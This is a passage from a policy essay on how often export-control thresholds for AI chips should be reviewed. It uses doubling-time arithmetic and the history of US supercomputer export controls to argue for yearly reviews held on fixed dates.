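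The largest sites are also becoming easier to find. Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts in September 2026, more than 2,000 times the power of three GB300 racks, which are enough to reach the November rule's threshold. Nobody could hide the power use or chip orders of a site that size.

Growth in sales also has a drawback for governments. If smugglers divert a constant share of all chips, the computing power they divert also doubles every nine months. Governments can then still control the most advanced work, but the amount of hardware outside their control keeps growing.

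### How often to review a threshold

A threshold lasts longer if regulators set it well above the lower bound, but they then give up control over the machines in between. If the lower bound doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches the threshold is

doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ lower bound)

The American thresholds doubled every 13 months on average from 1991 to 2002. If the lower bound rises at that rate, a threshold set 50% above it would last less than eight months, and one set at twice the lower bound would last 13 months. These figures fit Goodman and colleagues' advice to review both bounds at least every 12 months. Officials who ran the four-tier system hoped for a policy that would last 18 to 24 months, which at this rate would have required a threshold about three times the lower bound.

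Legal delays matter too. From 1998, the president had to give Congress six months' notice before raising the level at which exporters had to notify the government of a sale to a tier 3 country. The lower bound would have risen by almost 40% during those six months. In October 2000, Congress cut the notice period to 60 days, which reduced the rise to about 11%.

An automatic formula would avoid such delays. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them. A government could tie the threshold to the performance of the best machine that has sold 100,000 units. But a formula based on sales would release a machine from controls even if it had just become powerful enough for a dangerous new use, so someone would still have to review what such machines could be used for.

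AI chips probably need a review at least once a year. If the computing power that restricted buyers can gather grows as fast as sales, the lower bound will be 2.5 times as high after a year. Checking that bound every six months would be better and would take fairly little work. The list of dangerous uses changes more slowly, so a full yearly review may be enough, with an extra one when a new model or training method greatly reduces the number of chips a task needs.

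Reviews also need fixed dates. Goodman and colleagues observed that governments tended to put reviews off until manufacturers complained loudly enough. Governments are then likely to change a threshold that costs companies sales, but much less likely to change one that has become too weak, because nobody loses money from a weak threshold.
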